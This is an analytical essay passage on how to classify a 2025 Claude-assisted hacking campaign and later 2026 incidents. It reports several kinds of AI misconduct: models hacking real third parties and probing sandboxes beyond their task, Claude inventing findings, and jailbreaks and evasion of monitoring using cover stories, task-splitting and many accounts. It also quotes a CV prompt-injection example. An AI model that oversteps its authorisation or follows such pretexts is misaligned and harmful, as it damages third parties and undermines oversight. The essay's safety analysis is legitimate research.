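Cases at the far end, in which no user wanted any harm, are not misuse. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's models took harmful actions on the real internet during security tests. Anthropic identified two recurring alignment issues in these incidents: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

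In the third variant, a user makes a weapon by accident. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced person who experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine. The person's intent is "effectively zero", so this is not misuse under any of the three definitions. If the exploit escaped and did damage, it would be an accident under Grace's scheme. Shah and colleagues would call it a mistake, provided the model did not know what it was building. Misuse would begin if the user realised what the program could do and decided to sell it.

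Guru and colleagues nevertheless want their scoring method to register such a case. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Their method adds its components instead. With hypothetical scores of 0 for intent, 8 for capability and 7 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 15. Addition makes sense for deciding what to investigate, because a working exploit is dangerous whatever its maker intended. But Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case of "misuse" is, which stretches the word to cover a user who meant no harm. The 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100, which should not be read as a measure of how malicious the operators were.

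The fourth variant involves a real penetration tester. Her contract covers one company's servers, but her agent finds a password that also works at a supplier and uses it to break in. The commands could be identical to those in the 2025 campaign. She did not want the break-in, so it is not misuse. In DeepMind's terms, it is misalignment if the agent knew that the supplier was off limits, and a mistake if it did not. If she noticed the break-in and let it continue, she would be misusing the agent from then on.

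Criminals can look a lot like this tester. Anthropic found that one Russian-speaking extortionist kept a scope file for each target, much as a tester would. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A developer with only a session's record may therefore be unable to tell whether the session was misuse.

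### Why the model helped

The main objection to the label "misuse" is that it explains why someone attacked 30 organisations but not why Claude carried out the attacks. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce scripts, contracts and posts. Claude refused, however, when this person asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The user's broad purpose was the same throughout, so bad intent alone can't explain why Claude helped with some requests and refused another. An explanation of the 2025 campaign also has to include the cover story, the splitting of the work into small tasks, and whatever in Claude's training let these methods succeed.

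Anthropic's own research gives the objection some support. Anthropic (2026) tested models from six developers for alignment failures in simulations. The two broad kinds it studied were "harmful compliance", in which a model follows a user's harmful request, and a model pursuing motivations of its own. So Anthropic, which classed the 2025 campaign as misuse, has classed rather similar behaviour in simulations as an alignment failure. The match is imperfect because the campaign's operators had disguised the harm in their requests.

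Defenders of the label can reply that an act is still the adversary's when a determined adversary gets past a safeguard. A burglar who fools a locksmith is still the burglar, even if the locksmith was careless. Shah and colleagues' scheme takes this view, listing training a model to refuse harmful requests as a defence against misuse, alongside monitoring and limits on access. Under this scheme, an event is still misuse when a jailbreak gets past that training.

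Hoffmann gives a reason to expect such failures even from a careful developer. Models lack the context to recognise malicious intent, so a barrier that stops them from writing phishing emails will probably also stop them from writing some ordinary emails. Barriers against malware may similarly make harmless programs worse. In her view, a system that nobody could misuse would often be barely useful.

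A theft is the thief's act even if the model helped at the first request, so an incident can be misuse whether or not the adversary was determined. But how hard the adversary had to work indicates how strong the safeguards are. A model whose safeguards fail only against a skilled team with purpose-built software is much better protected than one that accepts any one-line excuse. Both failures would be misuse, so a developer that learns only that its model was misused does not know which problem it has.

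Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that people can deliberately misuse a system only if it is aligned enough to follow their goals. They are writing about future AGI, though they think a milder version of the same tension may exist today. Claude's behavior fits their point fairly well, because it mostly did what the operators wanted, apart from inventing findings. Calling the campaign misuse therefore takes Claude's compliance for granted, when the objection is that this compliance needs explaining. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also describe an aligned system, as a first approximation, as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want, but in the 2025 campaign the designers and the users wanted opposite things.

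## Alignment failure: a model that was deceived into helping

If a model's developer and its user want opposite things, the model can't be aligned with both. So whether the 2025 campaign was an alignment failure depends partly on whether one compares the model's behaviour with what its user wanted, what its developer specified, or the interests of the people its actions affected.

### Aligned with whom

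Claude was well aligned in 2025 if alignment is judged by the user's intentions. The operators wanted to break into networks and find useful data, and Claude worked towards that for hours at a time with little supervision. Its invented findings got in their way, but Anthropic reported no sign that Claude was trying to hinder them. It attributed the findings to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements.

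Claude did much worse when judged against its developer's specification, meaning the behaviour that Anthropic tried to instil through rules and training. Helping to steal data clearly violates that specification. But Anthropic also wants Claude to help real security testers. If the specification allows Claude to help with what looks like an authorised test, Claude may have followed it, given the information it had, and still done something Anthropic never wanted.

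The campaign also fails when judged by the interests of those affected, since the breached organisations lost data and had not consented. But a model can fail this standard without being defective. If someone forged a client's consent so well that no human expert would have spotted the forgery, a model that relied on it would still harm the client.

Training that improves a model by one of these standards can make it worse by another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other approaches could in principle avoid this. In 2025, Claude's skill at carrying out instructions made it more useful to the operators.

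### What the model has to know

Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment is narrower, because the system has to cause the harm "knowingly". Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that gives confident answers which human checkers accept, although the system knows they are wrong. They call it a mistake when the system does not know it is causing harm, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

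The campaign fits this category badly, even though a deceived Claude may seem at first to have made a mistake in this sense. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as involving "a short sequence of outputs", but Claude's work went on for days. They also assume that no adversary is behind a mistake, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to deal with most mistakes. In 2025 an adversary deliberately misled Claude. Tests for honest errors could easily miss a weakness that appears only when someone lies to the model.

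In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that "knowingly" relies on a "very expansive notion" of knowledge, which includes an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned and harm that it makes no attempt to hide. If training had left Claude with a habit of accepting any claim of authorised testing, someone could argue that the habit was such a bias and the campaign therefore misalignment. That seems a stretch, since a habit of trusting people is not knowledge that they are lying. The campaign is misuse under Shah and colleagues' scheme either way, and whether it was also misalignment depends on what was going on in Claude when it complied.

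### Three diagnoses of the jailbreak

Claude may have believed the operators. If so, its dispositions were good, and it would have refused had it known it was robbing a company rather than testing a client's defenses. Anthropic gave roughly this account, writing that the operators "convinced Claude that it was being used in defensive cybersecurity testing". The only evidence it gave for this was that Claude went along. In September 2026, after studying some later incidents, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The same caution applies to the 2025 campaign, for which Anthropic has not even published what Claude said.

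Claude may instead have had grounds for suspicion and carried on, which would point to a weak disposition to refuse. It created a hidden account for later use and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Testers sometimes copy data or leave themselves a way back in to show a client what a real attacker could do, so the hidden account alone does not prove much. The sorting is harder to explain, because a client who pays for a security test wants a list of weaknesses and has little use for a ranking of its own secrets.

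A third diagnosis is that Claude lacked context because no single task revealed the purpose. A request to check whether a password works, for example, reveals very little. Anthropic reported that Claude kept a separate context for each target, so an instance working on one company may have had no sign of the other 29 or so. But Claude also kept its operational context across sessions that spanned several days, and it wrote documentation that covered an attack from the first discovered services to the extracted data, so an instance with that documentation did not lack context.

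These diagnoses could all be correct for different instances of Claude, so there may be no single reason why Claude complied. An instance that tested one password may have lacked context, while the one that compiled the records either believed the cover story or passed over good reasons to doubt it.

### The deceived accomplice and the wilfully blind one

Criminal law has an old version of this problem. Suppose a thief claims to own a house and hires a removal man to empty it. If the story is convincing, the removal man is innocent. If he notices the broken lock, suspects the truth and decides not to ask, he is wilfully blind, and many courts would treat him much as if he had known. If he never wonders whose house it is, even though the broken lock is in plain view, he is careless.

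A model with a false belief is like the deceived removal man. A weak disposition could correspond to wilful blindness if some suspicion arose, or to carelessness if none did. A jury infers whether a person was suspicious from what he said and did. It is less clear what would count as suspicion in a language model, though a written remark that the job looks like a real attack would be some evidence.

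Comparing Claude to a removal man is unfair to Claude in one way. A removal man remembers the whole day, but an instance of a model has only the text in its context, so splitting the attack among many instances is like hiring thirty removal men to carry one chair each. Even so, Claude could have asked for proof that the network's owner had agreed to the test, or stopped when the work no longer resembled one.

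### Evidence that would separate them

The diagnoses make different predictions, at least roughly.

| Evidence | False belief | Weak disposition | Missing context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do | Claude accepts the story and reasons sensibly from it | Claude mentions warning signs and explains them away, or ignores obvious ones | The task contains few warning signs to mention |
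| Refusals after testers remove the cover story | Much more frequent | Only a little more frequent | Still rare for single tasks, frequent when Claude gets the whole plan |
| Reaction to evidence that the client never agreed | Claude stops | Claude often continues | Claude stops once the evidence reaches the instance doing the work |

Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign contains no reasoning traces, refusal rates or tests with altered evidence. Reasoning traces alone would not settle whether the model was deceived into helping, because models do not always write out everything that affects their decisions. Tests that change what the model is told and measure what it does are more informative, and Anthropic later ran such tests on a different kind of incident.

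### Incidents in which nobody intended an attack

In 2026 several organisations found that their AI systems had attacked real targets without anyone wanting them to. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6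 repeatedly tried to abandon its broken exercise, could not, and broke into a third party's machine. The evaluators did not want any of this, so these models also failed to do what their users intended, which Claude had largely done in 2025. Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, but later attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done.

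In the summer of 2026, in another incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. It gave each model an exercise with no honest solution, told it truthfully that it was in a cyber evaluation, and let it find a message board with other agents' notes on how to attack Hugging Face. The test did not include a false client, the deception that explains at least part of the 2025 campaign. Anthropic tested eight production models, and none attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, attacked it in 38 percent of runs. This suggests that training can produce a disposition to attack, but the simulation provides little evidence about how OpenAI's models acquired it.

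CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, whose AI research system engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people".

### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

To find out why its models had acted as they did, Anthropic cut the transcripts at chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw, and let the model continue. Anthropic repeated this many times and counted how often the model went ahead.

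Further evidence that the target was a real company made no difference to Opus 4.7, as expected, because the model had already recognised this. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays and 67 percent of replays that added a registration record for a business that was years old. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23 percent, and nearly all of those actions only read data. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero.

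This looks like a false belief about permission. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it always acknowledged that it had none. The belief was therefore easy to correct. The model had also hardly examined it, raising the question of permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 percent of the replays, so it seems more careless than well deceived.

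Mythos 5 behaved differently. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate instances of it, which judged 79 percent to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made this judgement in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but not while it was working on the task.

Anthropic then added signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the malicious package. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by that route every time, though in 22 percent of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to stay within the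 exercise stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier.

This is the pattern of a weak disposition, and it is fairly close to wilful blindness. Mythos 5 wrote several times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, but it never wrote this about a step that was itself harmful. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weakly suggestive results.

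Training probably explains part of this. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible. It released a version trained without them, which employees found more usable, and now considers removing them a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still could not identify a single root cause.

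Someone could test the 2025 campaign with similar replays. The operators lied about having permission, so the closest comparison is with Opus 4.7. They could insert a notice that the network's owner has not agreed to a test, and count how often Claude continues. The result might differ, because Opus 4.7 is a later model, was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and had been given a real exercise by people who meant no harm.

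### How often agents hold back in long tasks

Anthropic also tested its models in end-to-end simulations. In one, the agent received a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Across 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In a second simulation, the agent had ordinary software work that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

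| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models generally tried to leave the sandbox less often, but harmful actions in the hacking exercise did not fall as steadily. Opus 5 took them more often than Opus 4.6. A model that behaves well in ordinary software work can evidently still take harmful actions in a task that begins with permission to hack something.

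These percentages are hard to apply to real use. In every harmful run of the exercise that Anthropic reviewed, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The auditor also pushed for bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Since no user lied about who had authorised an attack, the simulations measure whether a model stays within limits while pursuing a legitimate task. The rate that matters most for the 2025 campaign is how often a model refuses a disguised malicious task, which the simulations do not measure.

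### The Mexican intrusion: refusal, then compliance

One criminal case gives a glimpse of how the same model responds with and without a false pretext. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal data that included tax records and patient files, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Researchers recovered records from the attacker's servers showing 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands over 34 sessions, a much better record than the public has for the 2025 campaign. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, published the findings in February, and Anthropic responded that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

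At first Claude refused requests it correctly identified as offensive hacking. The operator then stopped asking outright and supplied background material on penetration testing, which carried over from one session to the next. After that Claude complied. On one server it took steps nobody had asked for, including some that cover an intruder's tracks, though Check Point Research considered these steps consistent with the material Claude had received.

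The change in Claude's behaviour is evidence that it had some disposition to refuse and that the operator's framing of the work was enough to overcome it. It is weaker evidence that Claude held a false belief, because background material on hacking techniques doesn't prove that a client consented, and the operator's instruction to act as an elite hacker didn't claim permission either. We can't estimate a refusal rate from one operator's use of Claude outside a controlled test.

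The diagnosis also depends on whether the instances that complied had any record of the refusals. A new session normally starts without the earlier conversation, so a later instance may have had no access to an earlier one's warning, and missing context would then explain part of its compliance. But Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes Claude as warning the user of malicious intent "during their conversation" and eventually complying. If both happened in the same session, Claude's warning was still in its context when it complied, and a weak disposition is the more likely diagnosis.

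## Security failure: whose protection was overcome

The operators of the 2025 campaign got past the network defences of some targets, Anthropic's account controls and a protection that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Each of these was a security failure, and the last was one whether Claude believed the operators or overlooked signs that they were lying.

### The targets' networks

The breached networks are the clearest case of a security failure, because unauthorized people got in and took data. Anthropic's example of a break-in starts with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. Attackers value these flaws because a server can often reach internal systems that are closed to the public. Claude confirmed that its exploit code worked by getting the target's server to send a signal back. After the operator approved the break-in, Claude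 looked for administrators' control pages and the internal addresses where cloud servers get their settings.

Credentials stored inside the networks, including certificates in configuration files, then helped the attack to spread.

This is good evidence that some protections failed, but it does not show that they were poor. Anthropic did not report whether the flaw in its example was already known, whether a fix existed, or whether any victim had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic's warning. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. That makes it more likely that the victims could have stopped it, but attackers can also use familiar techniques to find flaws that nobody knew about.

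### Anthropic's service

An AI service can check who opens an account, restrict what account holders do, and monitor their use for signs of abuse. Graham's written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), describes how the operators evaded Anthropic's controls. They connected through a network that disguised their location, and they used many accounts to run separate instances of Claude on different parts of the attacks. The requests from one account could look harmless even though the requests from all the accounts together showed an attack. An instance of Claude would not normally have access to other accounts, so Anthropic was much better placed to spot the pattern.

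The testimony also helps date the start of the campaign, which Anthropic's reports did not give. According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", when one of its automated systems prompted an immediate human investigation. Two weeks may be reasonable for finding a disguised operation, but Claude took only one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness. The word "confirmed" also allows for earlier activity that Anthropic could not establish.

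So the monitoring worked, but too late for a handful of organisations. In the statement, Graham does not explain what the operators had to prove to open their accounts, so it is unclear whether they defeated an identity check or never faced one.

### The model as a system under attack

In Claude's case, the protection that failed was its training to refuse. Graham told Congress that the campaign had not compromised Claude's code, and he also wrote that the operators "jailbroke" Anthropic's models. These statements are compatible because the operators got past the training by sending Claude text, as any customer can, without altering the model.

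Graham added that they did this "in some instances" by deceiving the model, but did not explain what happened in the others. Anthropic has not published the prompts or said how many attempts the operators needed. Claude's work on the attacks shows that its refusals failed, but not whether they were weak or the operators were unusually persistent.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The operators were Claude's users, and they lied to it directly. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the user can be honest, and a third party plants instructions in something the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate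 for interview. If the model obeys, the candidate has taken control of the recruiter's tool without having access to it.

Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Hoffmann describes jailbreaking as relying on prompt injection by users. Both get a model to act on text it should have treated as untrusted. But a jailbreak makes the model act against its developer's wishes, while an injection of this kind makes it act against its own user. This affects who is likely to report the problem. A recruiter whose software recommends an unsuitable candidate has a reason to complain, whereas the operators of the 2025 campaign had a strong reason to keep quiet.

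Nothing that Anthropic has published suggests a prompt injection in the 2025 campaign. A later group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, did use one.

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking group that attacks companies for money. It planted instructions in a sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations and obtained the credentials stored there, including the vendor's keys to several AI services. The group then used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

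### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, had permission to write in a system folder where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

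Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. To overwrite the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it.

The compiler's own user misdirected it, so a model can be a confused deputy even if its user is the attacker. But the deputy must have some authority that the attacker lacks, and Claude had no right to enter the targets' networks. It used hacking tools that the operators had supplied and logins that it had stolen for them. The operators could have used these themselves, though more slowly, so Claude gave them skill and labour but no additional authority.

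David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule makes the difference easy to test. In the GTG-50020 case, it would have put the vendor's keys out of reach, because the attackers who wrote the instructions had no right to them. It would have changed nothing in the 2025 campaign, since Claude had no special access for the operators to use.

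Someone could reply that Anthropic allows Claude to help real security testers, and that the operators got this help by posing as testers. That is closer to ordinary fraud than Hardy's case is, because Claude's decision to help depended partly on who the operators claimed to be, whereas Hardy's compiler did not have to judge whether its user was honest.

The flawed server in Anthropic's example is a better candidate for the confused deputy. It sent requests on an outsider's behalf to systems the outsider could not reach, much as the compiler wrote to a file its user had no right to change.

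### Whether a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability

A jailbreak is an input, so the dispute is about the weakness it exploits. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of an attack from an international standard, which counts an attempt to make unauthorised use of an asset as an attack. The operators broke Anthropic's usage policy, so their use of Claude was unauthorised. If Claude's readiness to accept their story made this possible, that readiness was a weakness they exploited in an attack, which is roughly what security engineers mean by a vulnerability.

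Some existing classifications support this view. Hoffmann counts attempts to get around a model's safeguards as a category of attack on AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue with a security category called "Model Bypass". A jailbreak would seem to belong in that category.

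The opposing view is that a trained tendency to refuse was never a security boundary, meaning a limit that software enforces whatever anyone types. David C draws a comparison with SQL injection. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and attackers used to type SQL commands into web forms for the database to run. Programmers can enforce a boundary against this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user types as data.

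A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and much of his reasoning also applies to refusals, though he was not writing about them. A false claim to be a security tester reaches the model as text, along with the request, and training can make a refusal more likely but cannot guarantee one. Hoffmann adds that effective patches for a model's weaknesses may not exist, and that a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones.

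Conventional reporting of security vulnerabilities also fits the campaign badly. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it assumes the victim is whoever runs the attacked system. Anthropic ran Claude, but the stolen data belonged to other organisations. They also distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. The jailbreak was both a security and a safety problem, because the operators attacked Claude to use it against others.

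The broader use of "vulnerability" seems more sensible. A guard who will open the door to anyone in a uniform is a weakness in a building's security, even though he is not a physical barrier. But those who reject the word are right that developers can't fix this kind of weakness in a model the way they would fix a faulty database query. That does not excuse developers. If refusals are not a boundary, developers need protections that work when refusals fail, such as the monitoring that eventually caught the operators.

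The weakness could be a vulnerability and still result from a fault in training. The AI Vulnerability Database lists "Insufficient Training Data" under "Model Bypass", so the same weakness could count as both a security failure and an alignment failure.

### GTG-50014: attacks with a stolen key

A case from Anthropic's 2026 report is a clearer security failure. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, stole API keys during several break-ins. These keys are secret codes that let a customer's software use an AI service and identify the customer to bill. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50014, used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

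A key is a real boundary because the service accepts requests with a valid key and rejects those without one, whatever the sender claims. The attackers had no right to this key, so there was a security failure regardless of what Claude believed about the work.

It is less clear whose protection failed. Anthropic wrote in one passage that the attackers took the keys from their targets' software vendors, and in another that every key came from the environment of an Anthropic customer. Both could be true if the vendors were Anthropic customers. Anthropic also said that the group had not compromised Anthropic's own systems. But the attackers used a stolen key on Anthropic's service for three weeks, so the company's monitoring is also relevant.

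Stolen keys make monitoring harder, because the attacker's activity appears under the owner's name. A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and rotated the keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

The theft of the key may still have contributed little to the later break-ins. According to Anthropic, when the ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's keys, they moved their attack work onto them, which suggests they already had another way to use AI. The stolen key gave them free computing and disguised their activity, but they might have attacked the retail chain without it. The later attacks were also misuse, since the attackers intended them.

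### Whether the label blames the victims

A protection can fail without anyone having been careless, so calling an incident a security failure does not necessarily blame the victim. Hardy did not blame the loss of the billing records on the code that wrote the debugging output. That code was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder. To foresee the problem, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

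Some victims make an attacker's work easier. One member of GTG-50014 downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. It is fair to call those developers careless, and Anthropic reasonably advises organisations to guard AI keys as closely as their other important credentials. But the French retail chain had no control over how another organisation stored its key. If a vendor lost the key, even the key's owner may have had little control over the loss.

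The published evidence on the 2025 campaign does not show that any victim neglected a basic precaution. Anthropic was responsible for the service and the model, two of the three systems whose protections failed.

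## How much the AI did by itself, and whether that changes the cause

Claude did most of the technical work in the 2025 campaign, while people spent a few minutes on each stage. Whether this counts against blaming the thefts mainly on those people depends on how one measures autonomy, meaning how much an AI system does without a person directing it. One can measure the AI's share of the steps, of the working time, or of the decisions to go ahead, such as the decision to break in.

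### Steps, time and decisions

Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is closest to the share of steps the AI took. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. Counting the steps in the report's two timed examples gives a similar figure. Claude took 14 of the 16 steps in the break-in (88 percent) and 9 of the 11 in the database theft (82 percent). In both, the operator's two steps were to review the findings and approve the next move. This is only a rough check, because it counts a network scan the same as the approval of a break-in.

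A high number of requests is better evidence of automation than of autonomy. A password cracker, for example, makes no decisions but guesses much faster than any person could. Anthropic also pointed to the large gap between how much data Claude took in and how much text it wrote, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. That is somewhat better evidence that Claude was using judgement.

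The operator's share of working time is the operator's minutes divided by the operator's and Claude's combined minutes. Anthropic gave ranges, so the lowest share comes from pairing the operator's shortest time with Claude's longest, and the highest share comes from the reverse.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
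| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2/242 = 0.8% | 10/70 = 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5/365 = 1.4% | 20/140 = 14.3% |

The human share was therefore about 1 to 14 percent. If the jobs that took Claude longest also took the operator longest, the range narrows to about 3 to 5 percent.

These figures leave out the work of building the framework, which Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the most labour-intensive part of the system. If that work took 150 hours, it would add five hours of human work for each of 30 targets, more than Claude spent on the break-in. The human share would fall if the group reused the framework for more targets.

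The operators made a much larger share of the committing decisions. They chose the organisations and controlled the main approval points. Claude made some serious decisions too, such as creating a hidden account before anyone reviewed its work. In the break-in example, it tested its exploit against the target's server before the operator approved the attack. The framework managed the move from one phase to the next, so the operators had made some decisions when they designed it. This makes it hard to estimate what percentage of the decisions people made, but they clearly made most of the biggest ones.

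### Which measure bears on the cause

The measures differ because an approval counts as one step and takes a few minutes, but every later step depends on it. A man who hires a killer may spend ten minutes on the phone, while the killer spends two weeks preparing. The client did a tiny share of the work, but he is still a cause of the murder. The killer is also a cause, and the client's guilt does not reduce the killer's.

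The right measure depends on what one wants to explain. Claude's share of the steps and the time helps explain how a few people could attack 30 organisations at once. The operators' decisions matter more for judging whether the campaign was misuse, because misuse depends on the user's intent. None of the three measures shows whether Claude behaved as its developer wanted, since a model can do a lot of work well or badly.

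An approval is also weaker evidence of control if the person giving it barely checks the work. An operator with two minutes to review up to four hours of Claude's work could not have checked much of it. The operators of the 2025 campaign had a reason to check carefully, because Claude's findings were often wrong. A careless review would not have changed what they intended, but it may matter under laws that depend on whether an AI system acted without meaningful human oversight.

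### The study of 832 banned accounts

A larger set of cases helps show how unusual the campaign was. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because there was enough detail to work out which attack techniques the users had tried.

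The study summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that attackers have used, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups these methods, called "techniques", under "tactics", which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The study recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

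Most users were less ambitious than the operators of the 2025 campaign. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement (moving between systems inside a breached network). Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent, but they were not measurably riskier than those that used the chat interface. So using an agent does not by itself indicate a highly autonomous attack.

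Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Over the same period, users turned to Claude more often to find accounts inside a network and to automate data theft, and less often for phishing. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The study also covers only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity left enough detail to analyze, so it can't show that attackers in general became more dangerous by the same amount. It also counts each account as a separate actor, although the group behind the 2025 campaign used many.

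Using many techniques was once a sign of a skilled, well-resourced attacker, but it no longer distinguishes attackers very well. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's summary of the study, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

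The group behind the 2025 campaign received the maximum score with 30 techniques. The median was 16, but several low-risk users had more than 30, so the number of techniques can't explain the score. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the actual or potential impact, and the model's contribution to the harm. This group was high on all three. It had suspected state backing, had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and had connected Claude Code to hacking tools so that Claude could run attacks itself rather than write code for someone else to run.

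Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high risk to this orchestration. It probably did matter, but the score is weak evidence of that because it partly measures the model's contribution. A group that carried out the same thefts with less help from Claude would have scored lower.

### What the ATT&CK catalogue left out

Guru and colleagues could match all 13,873 of their observations to categories in version 18 of the ATT&CK catalogue. But they found no entry for what they considered most dangerous: an AI system linking the stages of an attack, changing course based on what it found, and acting without human intervention.

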